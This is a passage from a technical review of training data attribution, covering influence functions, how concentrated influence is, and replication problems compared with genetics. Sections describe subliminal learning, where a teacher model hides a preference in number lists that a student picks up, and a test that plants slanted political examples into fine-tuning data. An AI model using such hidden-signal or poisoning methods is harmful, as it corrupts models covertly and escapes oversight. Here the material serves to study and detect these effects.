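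Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, use the term "data attribution hypothesis" for the belief that particular behaviours come from a particular set of training examples. They point out a hidden assumption, which is that this set is small compared with the whole training corpus. They drop the assumption and measure how much similar text surrounds a query:

density at the query = average, over all training texts, of their similarity to the query

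The similarity falls towards zero as texts become less alike, so the density is high if there are either a few near-copies or very many loosely related texts.

In a controlled test, Kirchenbauer and colleagues took 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and added paraphrases or exact copies to a model's fine-tuning data. This raised both the density of similar training text around those questions and the model's accuracy on them. The results were less clear for pretraining, where they compared a model with 6.9 billion parameters against its training corpus of about 3.5 billion text segments. When they calculated density from each query's 1,000 nearest neighbours, the model predicted text in denser areas slightly better. When they used a random sample of the corpus, the correlation reversed. Adding similar text to fine-tuning data clearly helps, but this simple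 measure of density explains little about ordinary pretraining.

### How concentrated influence was in 2023

Anthropic's 2023 study of influence functions directly measured how concentrated influence is among training sequences. For a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. For most queries, the highest scores followed a power law, in which very large values are rare but more common than under a bell curve.

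Even the highest scores were small. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the sequence would multiply the probability of the whole response by about 2.7. On a model with 52 billion parameters, scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries plotted had a sequence above 1. If a response has 20 word fragments and the model gives each a probability of 37%, its total log-probability is about −20, and a score of 0.1 would change that by 0.5%. Anthropic concluded that these responses came from the combined contributions of many sequences. Its plain-language summary, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), describes influence as falling between dependence on a handful of examples and an even spread over millions.

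The percentages are rough because they leave out negative influence. If many sequences raise or lower the probability at random, their effects mostly cancel, but summing only the positive scores still counts about half of them. Anthropic suspects that the true concentration is higher than these percentages. The totals also depend on chance, because the scores follow power laws and one very influential sequence can change the totals a lot.

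Influence may be less concentrated in larger models. For each of five queries, Anthropic published one influential sequence for its smallest model, which has 810 million parameters, and one for its largest. The scores for the largest model were 2 to 27 times lower. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic chose the sequences as illustrations and they were not always the top-ranked ones.

### Factual and reasoning questions

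Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked whether the pattern depends on the kind of question. They used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents for two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope between two points. To compare answers of different lengths, they divided each score by the answer's information content (its negative log-probability).

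| Result | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of individual documents | Usually higher, and varies more between questions | Usually lower and steadier |
| Scores for two questions of the same kind | Mostly unrelated | Often correlated |
| Answer appears in the top 500 documents, 7B model | 55% of questions | 7.4% |
| Answer appears in the top 500 documents, 35B model | 30% | 0% |

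For reasoning questions, the top documents often showed how to do the calculation. Code or mathematical text for computing a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others, even though the numbers differed. This suggests that the models had learned a procedure and weren't just looking up answers.

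The results don't quite support the conclusion that reasoning draws on more documents than factual recall does. For the larger model, the top documents held a slightly greater share of the total influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, though they also warn that the difference could be noise. Individual documents clearly had low influence on reasoning, but that doesn't imply the influence was spread evenly, and the results didn't clearly show that it was.

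The 5 million documents were also a small sample of the pretraining data, so reasoning could depend on rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents in the sample that contained steps of the answer but did not rank in the top 500. The top documents were also clearly relevant, which would be surprising if the important ones were all outside the sample.

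### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

In the behaviours so far, the influential documents usually have some visible connection to the query. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case where they have none, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
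2. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

How general this is remains in dispute. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences passed to the student in all eight new tasks tested. Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to a frozen model, but disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters. It was also strongest for add-ons of intermediate size. In one test, a student named wolves 50% of the time, up from 9%, but only 13% of the time without the system prompt it had seen in training. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the first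 comes from varying the task and the second from varying the training method and the prompt.

Data attribution should be useful here because it doesn't depend on what a document appears to be about. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using three models and three animals per model. They scored the number lists, retrained students on the highest- or lowest-scoring lists, and asked each student for its favourite animal 200 times.

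The results varied a lot. For one model and a preference for dogs, the 10% of word fragments with the highest EK-FAC scores were enough to produce the full effect, but the ranking worked much less well for the same model and a preference for elephants. Scoring whole lists was less reliable than scoring fragments, and in three of the nine combinations, EK-FAC's list scores were no better than chance. Simpler gradient comparisons did worse overall.

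The best fragment-level method was usually to look for "divergence tokens", the points where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. These make up about 10% of the data. But finding them requires the other teachers, which someone investigating a suspicious dataset wouldn't normally have.

Whether this behaviour comes from few examples or many depends on whether we count whole lists or fragments of them. The signal can be confined to a tenth of the fragments while those fragments are spread over a large share of the lists, which may be why averaging over a whole list loses it. Even if the ranking were correct, a person reading the ranked examples would see only numbers.

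### When a short list is an explanation

Suppose a model is trained on a million documents whose effects on a behaviour are all positive and add up, and the top 100 documents account for 2% of the total. Those 100 have, on average, 200 times the effect of the average document in the training set, so they are unusually influential. But removing them would leave 98% of the effect.

How many documents would it take to account for half? That depends on how quickly the effects fall off. One simple assumption is that the top fraction x of documents carries a share x^0.425 of the total, which gives 2% for the top 100:

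| Documents, from the top | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 (1%) | 14% |
| 100,000 | 38% |
| 196,000 | 50% |

The example is plausible, since its 14% for the top 1% is within the range that Anthropic found. The influence is highly concentrated by most standards, yet half of it is spread over almost 200,000 documents, which is too many for anyone to read. The top 100 might not resemble the rest.

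A short list of training examples works best for explaining memorised outputs. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) gives the example of a picture of a cat with the label "chair". A model can learn to call that picture a chair, but wouldn't do so if the picture had been left out of training, so that one example fully explains the answer. Language models are more likely to memorise a passage that occurs many times, but the copies are alike, so it is enough to show one and say how many there are.

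A short list of training documents often explains only part of why a model knows a fact. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes an experiment that searched for documents relevant to particular facts and replaced them during training. The model learned those facts less well but still did much better than the baseline, so the documents found by the search were only part of the cause.

For skills, the top documents are better understood as examples of the kind of text that helped. If one of them is a page of code that computes a slope, many other pages could have helped as much. The top documents are informative if they are typical of the lower-ranked documents that account for the rest of the effect. A researcher can check this by reading a random sample from further down the ranking.

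Dispositions, such as a tendency to flatter or to give harmful advice, can come from thousands of examples and still have a short explanation. In Kowal and colleagues' experiments on emergent misalignment, the fact that half of the fine-tuning data was bad medical advice explains more than any ten of the examples would. Subliminal learning is harder to explain because the data have no visible property to describe. The useful explanation there is that the data came from a teacher model that had been told to love cats.

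### Scoring groups of documents

If a behaviour comes from a kind of document, it makes sense to score kinds of documents directly. The groups can be sources, such as a website, or themes. Kowal and colleagues formed theirs with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activations into more recognisable features. For image generators, *GUDA* (2026) defines the contribution of a group, such as an artistic style, as the change in the output if the whole group had been absent from training. The most direct way to measure this change is to retrain the model without the group.

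Grouping also makes small effects easier to detect. In the earlier calculation, 50,000 equally important images required 1.2 million models. If a researcher instead includes or excludes images in blocks of 100, each of the 500 blocks accounts for 0.2% of the variation, and 12,000 models are enough at the same threshold. This assumes that the images in a block shift the margin in the same direction.

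When the examples in a group have opposing influences, the group's score can be misleading. Four examples with influences of +3, +3, −3 and −3 add up to zero, as do four examples with no influence at all. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) measure this hidden variation as half the variance of the individual scores, which is 4.5 for the first group and zero for the second. In tests on small models, estimated effects tended to have larger errors for groups with more hidden variation. Splitting a group into clusters of similar examples shows which parts oppose each other, and the clusters' scores still add up to the original total.

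Geneticists group variants similarly in pathway analysis, which tests whether a trait's associations fall near a set of related genes, such as those involved in bone growth, more often than chance would predict. Yengo and colleagues repeated this analysis on seven height studies, with between 130,000 and 5.3 million participants. The same broad groups of genes stood out at every size. About 250,000 participants were enough to identify the relevant biology, but finding the individual variants took millions.

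This is encouraging for data attribution because it suggests that researchers could learn which kinds of data matter long before they can reliably rank single documents. Ruis and colleagues did something close to pathway analysis when they counted the sources of their top documents. For reasoning questions, the programming forum StackExchange appeared near the top about ten times as often as its share of the data would predict.

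However, being common near the top is different from having a large total effect. The invented figures below divide the million documents from the earlier example into three sources:

| Source | Documents | Number in the top 100 | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 10,000 | 70 | 6% |
| Textbooks | 90,000 | 25 | 24% |
| Forums | 900,000 | 5 | 70% |

The encyclopedia has 70 times as many documents in the top 100 as its size would predict, but removing all of it would reduce the effect by only 6%. Encyclopedia articles have the largest effect per document, so someone choosing which text to add might want more of them. Removing the behaviour would require dealing with the forums, even though few of their documents are in the top 100.

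## Do findings hold in a new sample, training run or model?

When thousands of causes each have a small effect, the ones at the top of a ranking are often there partly by luck. Geneticists learned this in the 1990s and early 2000s, when most of their published associations failed to replicate in other samples. Data attribution can have the same problem, because two training runs on identical data can rank the training examples differently.

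### Candidate genes

Before researchers could afford to test the whole genome, they usually picked a gene for biological reasons, such as its role in making a brain chemical, and tested a few of its variants in a few hundred people. *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (Hirschhorn et al., 2002) found more than 600 reported associations between common variants and diseases. Of the 166 studied at least three times, only six had replicated consistently.

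Depression is the best-known case. In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses for Major Depression*, Border, Johnson and colleagues (2019) tested 18 genes that had each been the subject of at least ten depression studies, using large samples of up to 443,264 people. They found no clear evidence for any of the proposed variants, alone or in combination with stressful experiences. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

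A calculation shows how so many studies could go wrong. The p-value of an association is the chance of seeing an association at least that strong if the variant has no effect, and the usual standard for a finding was a p-value below 0.05. Suppose a variant explains 0.01% of the variation in a trait, which is realistic for a highly polygenic trait. In a study of 500 people, its expected Z score is √(0.0001 × 500) = 0.22, and it meets the standard only if its observed score is above 1.96 or below −1.96. This happens 5.6% of the time, compared with 5.0% for a variant with no effect, so a positive result is almost no evidence that the variant has an effect. About a quarter of the positive results for the real variant would have the wrong sign, and all of them would overstate its effect at least eightfold.

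Researchers also tried many variants, traits and subgroups and tended to publish the combinations that passed, and population stratification added further false associations.

### A stricter threshold and a second sample

The GWAS threshold for a p-value is 5 in 100 million, which is 0.05 divided by a million. There are more than a million common variants, but neighbouring ones are correlated, so testing them all is roughly like running a million independent tests. If no variant had any effect, a million tests at 0.05 would produce about 50,000 false findings. At the GWAS threshold, the chance of even one false finding is about 5%.

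In studies of 500 people, the stricter threshold would have removed nearly all the real findings along with the false ones. Geneticists therefore pooled their samples in large consortia, such as the one behind the early height studies. They also began checking their top variants in a second sample. That check involves few tests, so it can use a milder threshold, such as 0.05/20 = 0.0025 for 20 variants. It also gives a new estimate of each effect, which matters because the first estimates are usually too high.

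### The winner's curse

Suppose the true effects of many variants follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that the noise in each estimate has a standard deviation of 2. The best guess at a true effect is then:

expected true effect = estimate × (variance of true effects) / (variance of true effects + variance of noise)

The fraction is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so a variant selected for its estimate of 8 has an expected true effect of 1.6. This overestimation is called the winner's curse. The estimates as a whole are unbiased, but the largest ones are mostly those that noise pushed upwards.

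The curse also makes replication harder than it looks. In a second study of the same size, the expected estimate would be 1.6, with noise of 2, and the chance of a p-value below 0.05 in the same direction would be only about 14%. A failed replication could therefore mean either that the first finding was false or that the second study was too small. Quadrupling the sample halves the noise and raises the fraction from 0.2 to 0.5.

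The same arithmetic applies to training examples. If a researcher estimates the effects of 50,000 examples with this much noise, the highest estimate will typically be about 9.5. That example's expected true effect will be about 1.9, while the largest true effect in the dataset will be about 4.2 and will probably belong to another example. Researchers can apply the same remedy by using one set of training runs to choose the top examples and a separate set to measure their effects.

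The fraction of 0.2 depends on the effects following a bell curve. If they follow a power law instead, as the highest influence scores in Anthropic's study usually did, an extreme estimate is more likely to be real and needs less shrinking.

### Testing one example at a time

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) treated the effect of a training example as a quantity that varies between training runs. They used two very small datasets so that they could test every pairing of a training image with a test image. One had 150 training images and 900 test images of handwritten digits, and the other had 500 training images and 500 test images from CIFAR-10.

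For each training image, the study compared ten networks trained with it and ten trained without it, using the last five checkpoints of every run. A t-test then compared the average change in loss (the leave-one-out effect) with the variation between models. The table gives the average p-value.

| What differed between runs | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters | 0.331 | 0.692 |
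| Only how the data were shuffled into batches | 0.025 | 0.487 |

In most settings, training randomness hid the effect of a typical image, and more so in larger models. On the digits, when only the batches varied, the average p-value was 0.025 for a two-layer network, 0.370 for a three-layer network and 0.786 for a vision transformer, a more complex type of network.

These p-values are better used to compare settings than taken literally. If no image had any effect, the p-values of a well-calibrated test would average 0.5, so an average of 0.692 means that these were too high. This is probably because the runs with and without an image started from the same parameters, which makes the difference between them less noisy, but the formula treats the runs as unrelated. The formula also treats all 50 × 50 comparisons between checkpoints as independent, which lowers the p-values.

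Nguyen and colleagues tested attribution methods in the same way. Influence functions were about as unstable as the effects they estimate. Gradient similarity with every gradient scaled to the same length was far more stable. Its average p-value on the digits was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the leave-one-out effect. They call this overconfidence, since a method can give the same answer in every run and still be wrong. They advised trusting attribution scores only for pairs of images whose effect is consistent across runs. Such pairs were rare but appeared in most of the experiments.

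### How many runs it takes

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic, arguing in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that the leave-one-out effect is "not broken, just noisy". Each training run draws one model from a distribution of possible models. Removing an example changes that distribution only slightly, so the difference between two individual runs mostly reflects randomness in training.

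Even perfect predictions of the average effects would then seem to fail. If S is the variance of the true effects across examples, N is the variance between runs and m is the number of runs averaged for each removed example, the highest correlation that any method can reach is:

√(S / (S + N/m))

Suppose that N is a hundred times S, which is an invented but plausible ratio for single examples:

| Runs for each removed example | Highest possible correlation |
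|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 0.89 |

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested attribution in a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. They followed each example's effect through training to predict how removing examples would change the network, then compared the predictions with the results of retraining. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs but approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of random seeds. They chose the seeds for the full and reduced datasets separately, so the agreement didn't depend on pairing runs with the same seed.

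This is good evidence that a low correlation with retraining can come from the reference rather than the method. But the evidence comes from one small network, and nobody could retrain a large language model hundreds of times to check a single document.

Treating models as a distribution can also reveal effects that an average misses, because an example can make training more or less predictable without changing the average result. In a regression with one input, removing one data point changed the average prediction most, while removing another changed it only modestly but made the models' predictions vary much more.

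Mlodozeniec and colleagues ranked random subsets of the training data by how much removing them changed the mean of the output, and separately by how much it changed the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 8% of their members for the concrete data and 11% for handwritten digits, close to the roughly 10% expected by chance. Someone who wants a model's output to vary less between training runs would therefore remove different data than someone who wants to change its average output. However, most attribution methods predicted the changes in variance poorly, and only the one that follows the whole training run did well.

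### Are influence functions fragile?

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* argued in 2020 that influence functions are unreliable for deep networks. Its simplest experiments classified iris flowers from a few measurements, using a network small enough for the researchers to calculate the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.97 when they trained the network with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

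Those figures cover only the flower with the highest loss and the top sixth of the training examples. In the paper's tests on larger image models, the quality of the estimates varied a lot between test images. On ImageNet, a very large image dataset, even the results of retraining were noisy.

The main reply came from Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They split the disagreement between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

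| Part | What causes it |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | The formula starts from the trained model, while retraining starts from scratch |
| Proximity gap | Damping keeps the parameters close to where they were |
| Non-convergence gap | An unfinished model would change with more training even if nobody removed anything |
| Linearisation error | The formula treats a curved response as a straight line |
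| Solver error | The algorithm only approximates the inverse Hessian |

They count only the last two parts as errors. The first three arise because the influence function concerns a small adjustment to an existing model, which they define as the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) described earlier. In every neural network they tested, the first three parts were larger than the other two.

They then removed random training images of handwritten digits and compared the influence function with three reference values. The table shows rank correlations for five kinds of network, from the simplest to more complex ones.

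| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity and aren't fragile. The last column supports this conclusion, although LeNet is a partial exception. The first two columns are harder to interpret. Bae and colleagues removed only 20 images per network, so a correlation between about −0.44 and 0.44 is compatible with no relationship. They also retrained only once for each image, and the previous calculation shows that even a perfect method could score close to zero on such a test.

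Averaging over more retrained models should help if the problem is noise, but not if influence functions estimate a different quantity. The concrete experiment suggests the problem is noise, at least for that network. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove, without assuming the loss has a single lowest point, that under certain conditions an example's effect traced through a long training run converges to the influence function, apart from movement in flat directions. In the same small network, the correlation between the two calculations reached about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions had little effect.

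So the original claim of fragility looks too strong for small networks trained for a long time. But developers often stop training large models early, and the non-convergence gap remains in those models. Bae and colleagues found that this gap was the largest of the five parts in a two-layer language model.

### Influence as a hypothesis test

Averages can also hide differences that matter to someone who will retrain only once. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, describe two harmful training examples whose removal has the same average effect. Removing the first raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in every run, while removing the second raises it by 1 point, but only in one run out of ten. Someone who retrains once should remove the first, but removing the second is better for someone who trains many models and keeps the best.

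They define influence as how easily a statistical test could tell models trained with an example from models trained without it. If results from the two groups of models follow bell curves with the same spread, influence can be measured by a single number, μ, the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. With a μ of 2.64, a test that gives false alarms 5% of the time would detect the example 84% of the time. With a μ of 0.1, the same test would detect it 6% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing.

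Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of retrained models for every example, so f-INE estimates it from a single run. At many points during training, it compares the query's gradient with the average gradients of two random batches, one that includes the example and one that doesn't. It treats the two sets of similarities as samples from the two distributions. It also trains a second model and subtracts that model's similarities to remove trends that would make the samples depend on each other.

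Panda and colleagues measured a method's consistency by how much the sets of examples it selected in different runs overlapped. They divided the number of examples in both sets by the number in either, so two lists of 100 that share 50 examples score 50/150, or 0.33. On handwritten digits, f-INE was much more consistent across random seeds than influence functions, TRAK or TracIn. The older methods were sensitive to tiny changes. Swapping the positions of two images in the training order greatly changed the influence of one of them.

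In a test of f-INE on a language model, Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned with three random seeds on a dataset to which 50 instructions with negatively slanted answers about Joe Biden had been added. The same was done for abortion. The test compared f-INE with LESS, a version of TracIn for language models that averages the similarities instead of comparing whole distributions. For Biden, f-INE placed more than 60% of the slanted examples in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS and the 20% expected from a random ranking.

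For example, LESS missed a short story about Biden's childhood that contained only a hint of criticism. The average similarities with and without the story were almost equal, but they differed greatly at some checkpoints. f-INE gave the story the μ of 2.64 used above.

The scores also varied less between seeds. Panda and colleagues divided the standard deviation of each example's score by the size of its mean, and on average this ratio was 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS. But the comparison may favour f-INE, because the method calculates μ at many possible cut-offs and keeps the value furthest from zero. This selection creates a small winner's curse, and by pushing scores away from zero it also makes the ratio smaller. Similarities from successive points in one run are also a poor substitute for independent runs, because they share the same starting parameters. The better detection of slanted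 examples is stronger evidence for the method than the lower variability.

### When is the largest influence too large?

Every ranking has a top, so it isn't surprising to find some examples with far more influence than average. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) tests whether the largest influence in a dataset is larger than one should expect. It does this for linear regression, where an exact formula gives the effect of removing any group of data points.

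The test relies on extreme value theory, which describes the maximum of many random quantities. If the data have no heavy tails, or if the group grows with the dataset, the maximum influence follows a Gumbel distribution, in which very large values are rare. For small groups in heavy-tailed data it follows a Fréchet distribution, in which huge values are much more common. To estimate what is normal, the researcher sets aside the suspicious points, divides the remaining data into blocks and records the maximum influence in each. For the Gumbel distribution:

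p-value = 1 − exp(−exp(−(observed influence − a)/b))

Here a is the typical maximum and b is its spread. The value of a is corrected upward because the full dataset is larger than a block.

Konrad and Kuschnig apply the test to a claim that rugged terrain helps African economies, although it hurts economies elsewhere. Earlier researchers suspected that the Seychelles, a small island nation, had too much influence on this result. The test supports that suspicion, with a p-value below 0.001. For the Seychelles and Lesotho together, the influence is 0.046, a is 0.036 and b is 0.007, which gives a p-value of about 0.21. Their joint influence is not unusually large because the two countries' effects partly offset each other.

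The groups that change a result most are not always the ones the test flags. In a dataset on law students, removing 77 people turns a clearly negative coefficient into a clearly positive one, but an influence of that size is not unusual under the test. Removing a group of 17 changes the coefficient much less, from −0.041 to −0.022, but the test flags that group's influence as excessive (p = 0.019). In a study of house prices in Boston, six of the 506 data points are responsible for a significant effect of crime, and their influence is also excessive (p = 0.001).

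The theory doesn't yet cover neural networks, and it assumes that a researcher tests only one set. The method accounts for the search through all possible sets of a given size, but Konrad and Kuschnig note that testing several coefficients or set sizes requires a further correction.

### Seeds, multiple tests and thresholds

Nobody seems to have counted how many attribution papers use several random seeds or correct for multiple tests, but the number of seeds varies. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used hundreds for a small network, and Panda and colleagues used three for a language model. Sindlinger and colleagues could run only one per condition in their filtering experiment, which they list as a limitation.

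Researchers seem to correct for multiple tests less often than they repeat runs. The t-test study covers 135,000 pairs of digits and 250,000 pairs from CIFAR-10, but its main text describes no correction. If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test at 0.05 would still produce about 6,750 false positives among the digit pairs and 12,500 among the CIFAR-10 pairs. Studies can also use very few queries. Nguyen and colleagues point out that Koh and Liang compared influence functions with retraining for only one test image.

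A multiple-testing correction like the one in GWAS would be easy to apply. With 50,000 training examples and one query, the significance threshold is 0.05/50,000, or one in a million. With 10,000 queries, it is one in ten billion. But such a threshold may not be meaningful, because it is meant to limit false positives when the true effect is exactly zero, and practically no effect in a neural network is exactly zero.

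With enough models, every example would pass, however small its effect. Suppose an example changes the margin by 0.001 and the variation from all other sources has a standard deviation of 1. With 100 million models, half of them trained on the example, the standard error would be 0.0002 and the Z score 5. The finding would be statistically secure but useless, because the effect is so small. GWAS of highly polygenic traits have the same problem, since larger studies keep finding variants with smaller effects.

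It makes more sense to choose the smallest effect that matters, say 0.05 on the margin, and test whether an example's effect exceeds it. Another option is to report how likely each selected example's effect is to have the opposite sign from its estimate. Konrad and Kuschnig's test also avoids the problem, by comparing an influence with what is normal for a maximum instead of with zero.

How strong the evidence for an attribution must be depends on how the attribution will be used. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken attributions could lead to data owners being compensated unfairly or people being blamed without cause. Naming one document as the cause of a harmful answer therefore needs strong evidence about that document. When the goal is to estimate what a whole website contributed, it would be a mistake to discard every document below a threshold, because the small effects of those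 documents can add up to most of the total, as the small effects of genetic variants do in missing heritability.

### Polygenic scores in other populations

A finding can replicate in a second sample from the same population and still fail in another population. In *Clinical use of current polygenic risk scores may exacerbate health disparities* (2019), Martin, Kanai and colleagues compared the accuracy of polygenic risk scores for 17 traits across ancestries. The scores came mostly from studies of people of European ancestry. On average, they were about half as accurate for people of East Asian ancestry as for people of European ancestry, and less than a quarter as accurate for people of African ancestry.

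A polygenic score can lose accuracy in a new population even if the causal variants have the same effects everywhere. The score often relies on a nearby variant that has no effect itself but is correlated with the causal one. If that correlation is 0.95 in one population and 0.5 in another, the nearby variant captures 90% of the causal variant's contribution in the first and only 25% in the second. Differences in how common the variants are also affect accuracy.

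Accuracy also varies among people of the same ancestry, where those explanations don't apply. In *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group*, Mostafavi, Harpak and colleagues (2020) found that among UK Biobank participants of white British ancestry, a score's accuracy could depend on the age, sex or socioeconomic status of the people in the original study and of those whose traits it predicted. For body mass index, for example, accuracy varied with age. Genes may have different effects at different ages, or other influences on weight may vary more at some ages, so that genes account for a smaller share of the variation.

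Using random subsets of documents avoids correlations between neighbouring documents, but properties that occur in the same documents are still correlated. If a researcher attributes an effect to formal style when it comes from the safety warnings that accompany it, the conclusion won't hold in a corpus where the two occur separately. A change in the training recipe, the amount of data or the size of the model is equivalent to a change in age in a genetic study.

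### From small models to large ones

Transfer between model sizes matters most in practice, because researchers usually want to explain large models but have the compute to retrain only small ones. The evidence for this kind of transfer is more encouraging than the evidence for transferring polygenic scores across ancestries. *Small-to-Large Generalization* compared how small and large language models respond to different choices of training data. Their predictions were generally highly correlated, so a dataset that made a small model better at predicting some text tended to do the same for a large one. The paper also examined how the small model's size affects its usefulness for attributing a larger model's behaviour and for choosing that model's training data.

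Even if the effects of whole datasets correlate highly between a small model and a large one, the effect of a single document may differ. Changing the whole dataset has an effect large enough to distinguish from training randomness, but one document's effect can be smaller than the difference between two seeds, so it may not transfer even between two models of the same size. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the effects are the same size, so results from a small model could rank datasets correctly and still overestimate or underestimate their effects on the large one. And if a small model can't do a task at all, it has no successful outputs to trace back to its training data.

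Which examples seem influential can also change as models and their training sets grow. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion word fragments, using a larger network for the largest amounts. For most grammatical patterns, the share of top-ranked sentences that contained the pattern changed only modestly. For reflexives such as "himself", the share was much higher in models trained on less text, while in models trained on more text, sentences with related structures ranked highly more often. Ranking sentences with the smallest model would therefore have overstated how much direct examples of reflexives seem to matter to the largest.

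Before relying on a small model, a researcher could compare rankings at two or three sizes that are feasible to train, with several seeds at each. If the rankings differ more between sizes than between seeds, they depend on scale, and extrapolating them to a much larger model is risky. If they differ just as much between seeds, the researcher would need to reduce the noise first.

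## Does changing the top-ranked examples change the behaviour?

A geneticist who suspects that a gene affects a disease often has to wait for a drug to test the idea. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales*, a 2026 review, estimates that a successful drug takes 10 to 15 years and more than $2 billion to develop. Someone who suspects that a set of training examples affects a model's behaviour can edit the examples and retrain the model, at least if the model is small. This test has several versions, which support different conclusions.

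### Deleting the top examples

The most direct test is to delete the top-ranked examples, retrain from the start and measure the behaviour again. Deleting any data can weaken a behaviour, so the researcher also needs to retrain after deleting the same number of random examples instead. A second control, deleting the documents a keyword search ranks highest, shows whether attribution found anything the search would have missed.

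Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 40% of test conversations. Retraining it without the 1,000 top-ranked examples lowers this to 34%, and retraining it without 1,000 random examples lowers it to 36%. The ranking then accounts for only 2 points of the 6-point drop, and even that difference may be due to chance. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Averaging ten runs of each kind reduces this to 1.3 points, which is still more than half the 2-point difference.

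If deleting the top-ranked examples has no effect, the ranking could still be right. Other copies of those examples may produce the same behaviour, or the top examples may account for only a small part of the total influence, like the 100 documents that accounted for 2% in the earlier example. The predicted size of the effect is also unreliable, since Rubinstein and Hopkins found that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing a group of examples.

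Testing single deletions takes a lot of computing. *LoRIF* (2026), which presents a method for storing compressed gradients in less space, deleted 50 randomly chosen examples one at a time from a training set of 1,024 for GPT-2 small, using 50 pairs of random seeds. For the average query, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects. The correlation is modest, but because the deletions were chosen at random, it describes ordinary examples and not just the top-ranked ones.

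### One more training step

Retraining a large language model for every query would take too much compute, so Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used a test they call the tail-patch in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, the paper that introduced TrackStar. They start from the finished model, take one training step on a single top-ranked passage and measure how much the probability of the query's answer rises. They repeat this for each of the top ten passages and average the results.

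In a model with 8 billion parameters, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more than those chosen by the keyword search BM25, although BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Many of TrackStar's passages that didn't state the fact seemed to help by making a common name or a type of answer more likely.

A tail-patch measures the effect of training the model on a passage now, which may differ from the effect the passage had during the original training. A passage that was never in the training set could pass the test, and the passage from which the model learned the fact could fail because the model has already learned everything in it.

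The tail-patch test also favours gradient-based methods, because the gradient similarity score is itself an estimate of the effect of one more training step. *LoRIF* compared several methods on GPT-2 small and found that those with a higher linear datamodeling score (LDS) also had higher tail-patch scores, except for one method that compares the model's internal representations and uses no gradients. This is decent evidence that the tail-patch can rank gradient methods for models too large to retrain. But the result depends on the step size, which the researchers had to tune by hand for their larger models.

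### Checking tail-patches against retraining

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the attribution question and ask how training on the model's output would affect its loss on the training data. They train two copies of the model for ten steps each, one to make the generated text more likely and the other to make it less likely. The training passages whose loss differs most between the two copies rank highest.

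This can work because gradient similarity, the dot product of the query's gradient and the passage's gradient, is symmetric. To a first approximation, a gradient step on the query changes the passage's loss as much as a gradient step on the passage changes the query's loss.

They tested the method on two small models in the style of GPT-2, one trained on Wikipedia abstracts and the other on books from Project Gutenberg. Their version of the tail-patch takes one step on all the top passages together and reports the change in the text's probability as a percentage, ignoring its direction:

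| How the passages were chosen | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 20 | Gutenberg, top 1 | Gutenberg, top 20 |
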